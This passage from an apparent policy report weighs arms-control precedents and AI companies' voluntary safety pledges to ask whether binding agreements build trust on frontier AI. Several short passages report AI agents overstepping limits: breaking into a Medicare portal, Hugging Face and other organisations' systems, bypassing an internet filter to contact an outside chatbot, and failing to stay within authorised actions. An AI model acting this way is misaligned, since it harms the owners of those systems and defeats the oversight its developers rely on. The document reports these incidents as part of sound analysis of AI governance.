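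Deterrence requires each side to understand the other's actions, though it requires little faith in the other's good intentions. Covert sabotage makes those actions hard to understand. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A government might therefore mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, or miss a real attack and the warning it was meant to send. It could also mistake an intrusion by a runaway agent, like the one in the Medicare portal, for the start of a sabotage campaign.

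The threat of sabotage might eventually make inspection more attractive, since a government could admit inspectors to show that a data centre ran only ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might inspect the site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets. This might answer China's objection to outside access, but they call the idea speculative.

Coalitions of interest are another option. The Chatham House paper describes Pax Silica, a US-led group, as cooperation based on supply-chain security and economic advantage, not shared democratic principles. It cites the AI scholar Anton Leicht, who thinks such deals might eventually support a stronger coalition than shared values would. Members that depend on one another for chips, minerals or power have a practical reason to keep their promises. But a partner may expect the others to keep those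 promises only while the bargain lasts. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented American technology as a way for partners to gain independence, but he also recalled that the Trump administration had scrapped an earlier export framework that put India in a second tier. The change helped India, but other buyers could see how much their access depended on who was president. China probably sees such a coalition as another attempt to contain it.

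### Rivals have reached agreements before

The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements during the Cold War despite deep hostility, which is the obvious objection to this argument. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and attribute American cooperation with the Soviet Union and China on weapons of mass destruction to self-preservation.

Supporters of the rivalry view reply that such agreements worked when neither side expected to win outright, or when cheating was easy to see. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance has more to gain by cheating than one adding a few missiles to an arsenal that is already large enough. Software is also harder to count than missile silos, although large data centres are visible from space. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that rivals would sabotage any bid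 for dominance, then neither side should expect to win outright, and the first condition is already met. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres, to keep the standoff stable.

The strong claim that form never matters is hard to defend. If binding rules made no difference, the United States could sign a treaty and ignore it, and China could accept inspection clauses without worrying about its model weights. Both states resist these commitments, which suggests that they expect some kinds of agreement to constrain them.

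The more modest claim, that form matters only once interests allow an agreement, fits the evidence better. But it can become circular if people infer governments' interests from whether they signed. To test it, researchers would need to judge those interests beforehand, for example by asking how large each side thought the gap between them was and whether either expected to win.

An agreement's terms can also change whether cheating is in a state's interest. In the table above, racing alone earns 3 and mutual restraint earns 2. If inspectors detected cheating so quickly that the other state resumed racing almost at once, the cheater would end up with close to the mutual-racing payoff of 1. Each state would then do better to show restraint as long as the other did, even though both cared as much as before about staying ahead.

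## Whether binding agreements build more trust: evidence from arms control

Agreements on frontier AI are too new to show whether binding texts build more trust than non-binding ones. Arms control has a much longer record. The table sorts four arms control agreements by whether they were legally binding and whether the parties could inspect each other.

| | Inspections | No inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
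| Legally binding | INF Treaty (1987): both sides destroyed their missiles; ended in 2019 after accusations of cheating | Biological Weapons Convention (1972): the Soviet Union secretly broke it for about two decades |
| Not legally binding | Stockholm Document (1986) and its successors: mostly kept at first, later evaded | Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991–92): large cuts, but nobody could confirm Russia's |

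### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. Each promised to destroy all its ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and never have such missiles again. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

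Inspectors watched the destruction, monitored a missile plant in each country around the clock and visited missile sites at short notice. They named the site only after arriving in the country, and the hosts then had nine hours to get them there, according to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Even after the Cold War ended, neither government was willing to take the other's compliance on trust. By June 1994, American teams had made 749 inspections and Soviet or Russian teams 554, according to FAS figures that include plant monitoring, and each side had used all 105 short-notice inspections the treaty had allowed it by then.

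Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty stopped in May 2001, as the treaty provided, but its ban on missiles had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. Without inspections, each government could check the other's denials only against its own intelligence, although inspectors limited to declared sites might have missed the Russian missile anyway. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

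Five years passed between the public accusation and the American withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. On this view, a binding treaty can make a government slower to respond to cheating. But an earlier American exit would have freed Russia from the treaty sooner.

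The treaty did help later cooperation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes it as an example for later treaties on strategic nuclear weapons and conventional forces in Europe. Its legal form also helped when the Soviet Union broke up, because the parties could extend the existing treaty to 12 successor states. The United States also had to give six months' notice before leaving.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

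In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not other countries did. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) credit his decision with building momentum for the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

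The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme, running much of it through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it, and Western governments understood the size of the programme only after a senior scientist from it defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

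Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was genuine, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir that he and his colleagues had not believed it. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. Neither Nixon's unilateral promise nor the binding Biological Weapons Convention gave Soviet officials a way to check whether the American programme had ended.

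The United States also had less to lose by giving up biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill report that Nixon's scientific advisers considered them slow, unreliable and hard to store, with little use on the battlefield. The country had a large nuclear arsenal and kept its chemical weapons. American compliance is therefore weak evidence that the treaty could restrain a government that badly wanted biological weapons.

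Later attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stalled over access to Russian military laboratories. Negotiators then spent years on an inspection protocol for all the convention's members. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Because of the convention, a government with biological weapons does at least have to hide them, and no state now openly claims to have any.

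### The Stockholm Document and its successors

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) brought together 35 states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and their European allies. Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986), a state had to give the others at least 42 days' written notice of any exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. It also had to invite observers to the larger exercises, though it could keep them out of restricted sites. A government that still had doubts could demand an inspection, and the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted its yearly quota of inspections.

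The 1986 Stockholm Document was only "politically binding", meaning that governments expected one another to carry it out but took on no legal duty. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that the Soviet Union had, for the first time, accepted automatic inspections of its conventional forces deep inside its own territory. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty fifteen months later.

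Lundin, writing for the Toda Peace Institute, recalls that the military in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, strongly resisted inspection. There were too few inspections to prevent a surprise attack, and he thinks their main value was to create confidence that governments meant to comply. Schärli, who took part in the negotiations, examined the first 18 inspections. The reports suggested that governments wanted to follow the rules, although there were occasional rumours that some inspections had not been conducted in the right spirit.

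The Vienna Documents of 1990 and 1992 added further measures, and later versions followed. These texts were much more precise than the AI summit declarations, but they still had gaps. States did not have to give advance notice of an exercise if the troops themselves had no warning of it. Western governments later accused Russia of exploiting this exception and of splitting large exercises into smaller ones. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces near its border. Russia did not do so and invaded within two weeks.

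Binding agreements did not survive the same decline in relations any better. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as abandoned before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A year after the invasion, Russia stopped taking part in the transparency measures of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons.

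### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Eight days later, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. Neither leader signed anything, and neither side could inspect the other. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) notes that such measures do not need a legislature's approval.

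*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, though not all of that was due to these pledges. NTI puts the two countries' combined reductions in the thousands of warheads and calls them the largest single reduction of nuclear warheads. But that total includes weapons moved into storage, and Moscow planned to destroy only a third to a half of those it withdrew. Without inspections, outsiders cannot tell how many it destroyed, and American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. By 1996 the Russian military had proposed reversing the pledges if NATO's expansion required a military response.

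The pledges worked as well as they did because both governments wanted the cuts anyway. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons, and Bush was prepared to act even if Gorbachev did nothing. Many Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine. Bidgood and Revill suggest that the expected savings, which one official put at 11 billion roubles, may have helped persuade some of them.

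A similar unilateral pledge had much less effect in 1985, when Gorbachev suspended nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. He wrote privately to President Reagan but announced the suspension publicly the next day, and many American officials dismissed it as propaganda. In 1991, by contrast, an American diplomat briefed Gorbachev in person and Bush telephoned him before the broadcast. The two leaders were also on much better terms by then. Bidgood and Revill recommend discussing a pledge privately before announcing it, and taking measures that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse.

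Bidgood and Revill conclude that the 1991 initiatives helped prepare the way for START II, a further treaty on strategic weapons, and for cooperation on nuclear security. But START II never took effect, and there are still no binding limits on tactical nuclear weapons. After the INF Treaty ended, Russia said it would not be the first to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. That moratorium has since lapsed, but Dmitry Stefanovich argues in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study that it slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat.

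### What four cases can and cannot show

Legal form alone explains these results poorly. The worst breach was of a binding treaty, while two governments withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons under presidential pledges that were not legally binding. Inspection explains the results better, since governments mostly kept both inspected agreements in their early years. But it can't explain why the presidential pledges achieved so much, which is better explained by the two governments' shared wish for cuts.

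Four cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly with only one in each cell of the table. Three of the agreements date from 1986 to 1992, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly, and better relations could have produced both the inspections and the compliance. Nobody measured trust directly in any of the cases, so its growth has to be inferred from what governments agreed to next.

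### Whether high compliance means that treaties work

By the 1990s, many legal scholars and political scientists had concluded that states keep most of their international agreements with little need for punishment. They blamed most violations on vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or unexpected economic and social change. They therefore recommended clarifying the rules, helping states that were struggling to comply, and making states' conduct more transparent.

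Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the conclusion drawn from it. States choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect everybody to break. A high compliance rate might therefore mean only that most treaties require little of the states that sign them. This is a selection problem, because the treaties researchers can observe are not a fair sample of the treaties states could have made.

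They illustrate it with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same number of mistakes in each. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music, so the number of mistakes means little unless she also considers the difficulty of the pieces.

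For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is "depth", or how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would otherwise do. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each set tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Either could gain for a while by cheating on an agreed cut, so each threatens to punish cheating by raising its own tariffs again. In their example, the threat of retaliation for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal as cuts get deeper.

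Several arms agreements looked shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, would have let nuclear arsenals grow by 50–70%. The naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s was much more ambitious, and several countries violated it.

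Downs and colleagues also found that deeper cooperation tended to come with stronger enforcement. For more than twenty years, for example, oil tankers had discharged far more oil at sea than international rules allowed. After 1978, new rules required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rules were also easier to check, since an inspector can find a missing tank far more easily than an illegal discharge at sea.

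The argument shows that compliance rates alone cannot prove that treaties work, but treaties may still have an effect. The INF Treaty does not fit the argument easily, because both sides gave up a whole class of missiles although the treaty set no penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues questioned how deep such agreements were, because the Soviet political system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what it would have done without them. That is a fair point, but it makes their argument hard to test, since deep agreements often follow political change and a critic can nearly always credit that change rather than the agreement.

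Later researchers tried to separate the effect of joining an agreement from the reasons for joining. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that formally accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments tended to comply with it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of this effect reflected which kinds of governments accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them joined, and still found an effect. Legal commitments can probably change behaviour in some fields, but this evidence comes from monetary rules, which do not require a government to give up a weapon that its rival might keep.

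The selection problem also applies to AI. The summit declarations commit states to so little that even full compliance would be weak evidence of trust.

### Why states rarely accept enough inspection

Arms races are expensive, so if inspections can make cheating unprofitable, states should often agree to arms control. They rarely do, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't explain this, because a state can remove its rival's fear by allowing inspections. As in the earlier game, good enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary.

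An inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. A workable deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

A simplified version of their model, with illustrative numbers, shows how the first condition works. Suppose a secret weapons effort costs a state 0.5 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 10. Cheating then brings an average gain of 1.5. Suppose also that the deal gives the state benefits worth 3, which it loses if the effort succeeds, because the new weapon becomes known, or if the effort fails but inspectors detect it.

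Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect a failed effort. The chance that the state loses the benefits is 0.2 + 0.8*d*. Cheating leaves the state no better off if the average loss, 3(0.2 + 0.8*d*), is at least the average gain of 1.5, so *d* must be at least 37.5%. If success were worth 15 instead of 10, the average gain would be 2.5, and *d* would have to be at least about 79%.

The second condition sets an upper limit on inspection. Suppose any inspection good enough to detect more than 60% of failed efforts would also expose dangerous military secrets. A deal is then possible when the weapon is worth 10 but not when it is worth 15. States can still make a deal without inspectors if satellites or spies provide enough information.

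Coe and Vaynman found this pattern in three settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain opposed the inspections those limits would have needed, partly because they would have shown France how poorly prepared Britain was to provide the military help it had promised.

In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The organisation that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The demand for more transparency increased mistrust because the two sides understood the obstruction differently.

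The INF negotiations show that better procedures can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later limited access and developed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspection.

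Coe and Vaynman suggest two other ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors can reduce the need for visits. A third party could also inspect a site and report only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust that third party, however, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Nobody has shown that either method would work for every weapon.

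Their theory also fits some of the four cases better than others. It does not predict that states would sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which they had no good way to monitor, though it would predict the Soviet cheating. The model does not cover the presidential pledges, because it assumes that a state would want to arm without a deal. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can lead to agreements. The trade-off may therefore explain which inspections are possible better than when governments seek them.

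### How software differs from missiles

An inspector under the INF Treaty who watched a crew destroy a missile knew that one fewer existed. Watching a developer delete a model would prove much less, because the developer could have kept a copy.

INF missiles also had no civilian use, so both governments could ban them completely. Frontier models are commercial products as well as possible weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the dilemma of states that want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. Negotiators between the world wars faced this problem with aircraft and failed to solve it. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian ships.

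Battleships also took years to build, so rivals could respond before a state gained much by cheating, whereas a developer can change what a model is able to do in weeks by training it further.

Inspecting AI may also expose more than inspecting missiles did. The INF sensor could identify a missile without revealing its design, but inspectors with direct access to a model might be able to copy its weights. However, Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that hold few military secrets, and private companies run most frontier AI laboratories. That advantage will shrink as those companies do more military work.

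Biological weapons are probably the closest match to frontier AI among the four cases. Much of the research has peaceful uses, a weapons laboratory can look like an ordinary one, and knowledge matters more than the number of weapons. The worrying precedent of the Soviet programme is therefore more relevant to AI than the encouraging precedent of the INF Treaty. The match is inexact, because the data centres behind frontier models are much harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory.

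## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

Governments cannot observe the work inside most frontier laboratories, so they get much of their information about dangerous models from developers' own promises and reports. A long record of kept promises would give a foreign government some reason to believe the next one, but companies' record since 2023 is mixed. They have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep, while several have loosened the promise that could have restricted them most, which was to stop development if a model became too dangerous.

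### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

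Sixteen companies made a second set of promises around the Seoul summit in May 2024, this time to the British and South Korean governments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would assess and manage severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that posed extreme risks, but said governments would also have to regulate.

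Anthropic (2026) had already released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence that the company had kept its promise. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

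The 16 companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the search ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Scores on individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
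| --- | --- |
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report what their models should not be used for | 15 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every kind of risk named in the commitment | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

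Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. This resembles the selection problem in arms control, where high compliance may mean only that a promise required little. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the highest possible average is 20.8%, because the commitment was scored on three questions and none of the other five companies satisfied more than two. The low scores matter to governments because a developer's promises do not bind someone who steals its model's weights.

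A company could score zero on a promise it kept, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. If companies kept 80% of their promises but documented only half of the ones they kept, they would score 40%. The scores could greatly understate compliance, and a foreign government with good intelligence might know more than the researchers did.

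Scores based on documents can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps towards a commitment even when the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them did not make models that produce either. Even an accurate score would not show that a promise had changed anything, since the company might have done the same without it. The researchers recommend that companies publicly report what they have done to carry out a commitment, perhaps six months after making it.

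### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it had a deadline and a document to look for. ITU cites a civil-society tracker which found, after the February 2025 deadline, that six companies had fully met their commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025), which ran the tracker, named Mistral, Meta and xAI among the companies that had failed to keep every part of the promise.

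Meta and xAI have since published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded the status of nine companies as of 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded each company's safety practices using 37 indicators.

| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Published a framework | Reported under the G7 code | Overall grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
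| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalised open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The grades also depend on how each reviewer weighed the evidence, and the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves. The missing frameworks are stronger evidence than the grades, because Z.ai and Mistral were almost sixteen months late whatever one thinks of the institute's views.

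Z.ai is Chinese and Mistral is French, so missed promises are not confined to one side of the US-China rivalry. Some Chinese companies never signed any, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese developers often follow draft laws and official standards before these take effect, so they may have less need for voluntary promises. Foreign governments should therefore infer little about how carefully a Chinese company works from the fact that it hasn't signed one.

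The index also helps explain why OpenAI waited so long to warn the Australian government about the Medicare breach. In the institute's survey, OpenAI reported that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Its agent broke into the Australian portal about two weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so OpenAI seems to have had no notification rule of its own to break.

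### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels by their dangerous abilities and set safeguards for each level. If models became too capable for the company's safeguards, the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research centre GovAI, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

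Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had taught it a great deal about the benefits and shortcomings of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises the company's mixed assessment. By that assessment, the old policy had produced somewhat stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that later entered state law. But developers and governments still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. PC Gamer's headline gives the reason for the change more bluntly, saying that pausing alone is pointless while everyone else carries on.

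That reason is consistent with sincerity. Like a player in the earlier stag hunt, Anthropic could have meant its pledge in 2023 and later decided that its rivals would not follow. But an insincere company could give the same reason, so it does little to help a foreign government judge whether a pledge was sincere.

Anthropic and its critics disagree partly about what the company had promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider giving personal views, argues that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments. The post accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and holds the company responsible for that impression. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound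 the company. An official who relied on those conversations would have trusted the pledge more than an official who read the revision clause.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has largely given up hard limits and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pause pledges too. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

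Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support a slowdown or pause. But the institute reports that each would act only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. They have not settled what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

Such conditional promises are almost impossible to break. Suppose five companies each promise to pause if the other four do. They all keep their promises whether all five pause or none does. If none does, a government cannot tell whether the companies were willing to pause together or never intended to pause.

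The institute credits Anthropic with committing in Version 3.0 to let outsiders check whether it follows its procedures and to have them review its risk reports. Foreign governments might therefore learn more about how the company makes decisions, but have less assurance that it would ever stop.

Companies have also changed their rules on military work, which may worry rival states more. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic still objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Because of that loss, the refusal is better evidence of the company's intentions than a published principle. But when an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a strike on a school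 in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. Even a developer that is sincere about its limits may therefore be unable to tell a foreign government whether its customers respect them.

### Training pauses and a shelved release

Companies did stop some work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its own models broke into other organisations' systems.

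On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Eight days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

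These steps are more informative than a signature because they delayed valuable products. They also protected the companies, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits and investigations. A company with no interest in international restraint might have paused just to avoid those. For example, a foreign government might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is sincere, and assume that every sincere company would have paused. The pause should then raise its estimate to only 56% if four in five insincere companies would also have paused, but to 83% if only one in five would have.

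The government would also have trouble confirming the pauses. It could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but not whether OpenAI had stopped training or whether staff were still using the model. A rival worried about military research would care more about internal use than public release.

Outsiders also can't always tell whether a company is holding back a model voluntarily or under government orders. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release. When an American model is late, officials in Beijing may not know which of the two is the reason.

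News of a pause also usually comes with news of the failure that caused it. A foreign government might conclude that OpenAI was willing to stop when something went wrong but did not have reliable control over its agents. The pauses could therefore lead that government to trust the company's intentions more but its competence less.

### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower and better-coordinated AI development. He committed Anthropic to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, whether or not its rivals did the same. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this commitment.

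If Anthropic or OpenAI broke this pledge, the breach would be easier to see than a breach of a conditional pause, because the evaluators are either inside the company or they are not. But the announcement is easy to make, and its value to other governments will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they can see and whether they can publish criticism.

Existing outside tests often fall short on these points. The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered payment to outside testers, and that other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. OpenAI said that outsiders had finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". Embedded evaluators could examine a model before employees rely on it. A rival government would still have to decide whether to believe evaluators admitted by an American company.

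### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text at length. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

- "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use;
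- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on them.

These layers address weaknesses that the institute's reviewers identified. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, that OpenAI's leadership could override its safety advisers, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. A strong board committee would help if it could delay a model's release.

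The companies have a lot of freedom in how they carry out the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. The companies will meet regularly to write their own standards. In *Schellman CEO*, whose headline describes a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is fair because a good result may not mean much to outsiders if a company can choose its own auditor and test.

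The Accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the Accord's text, it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. None of its four layers requires a company to publish an audit, warn a government or stop training a dangerous model. In that respect the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to share information with governments and report to the public.

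Its wording on hacking would also do little to reassure a rival state. The companies promised to prevent their models from breaking into or using computer systems "in unintended ways". This wording covers an agent that breaks into a Medicare portal by accident, but not one that attacks a foreign network because its user told it to.

The government has since followed the Accord with the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. Its announced tasks do not include checking whether each company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee. Foreign governments would learn more if companies named their auditors and published the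 auditors' findings, especially if a bad finding then delayed a model.

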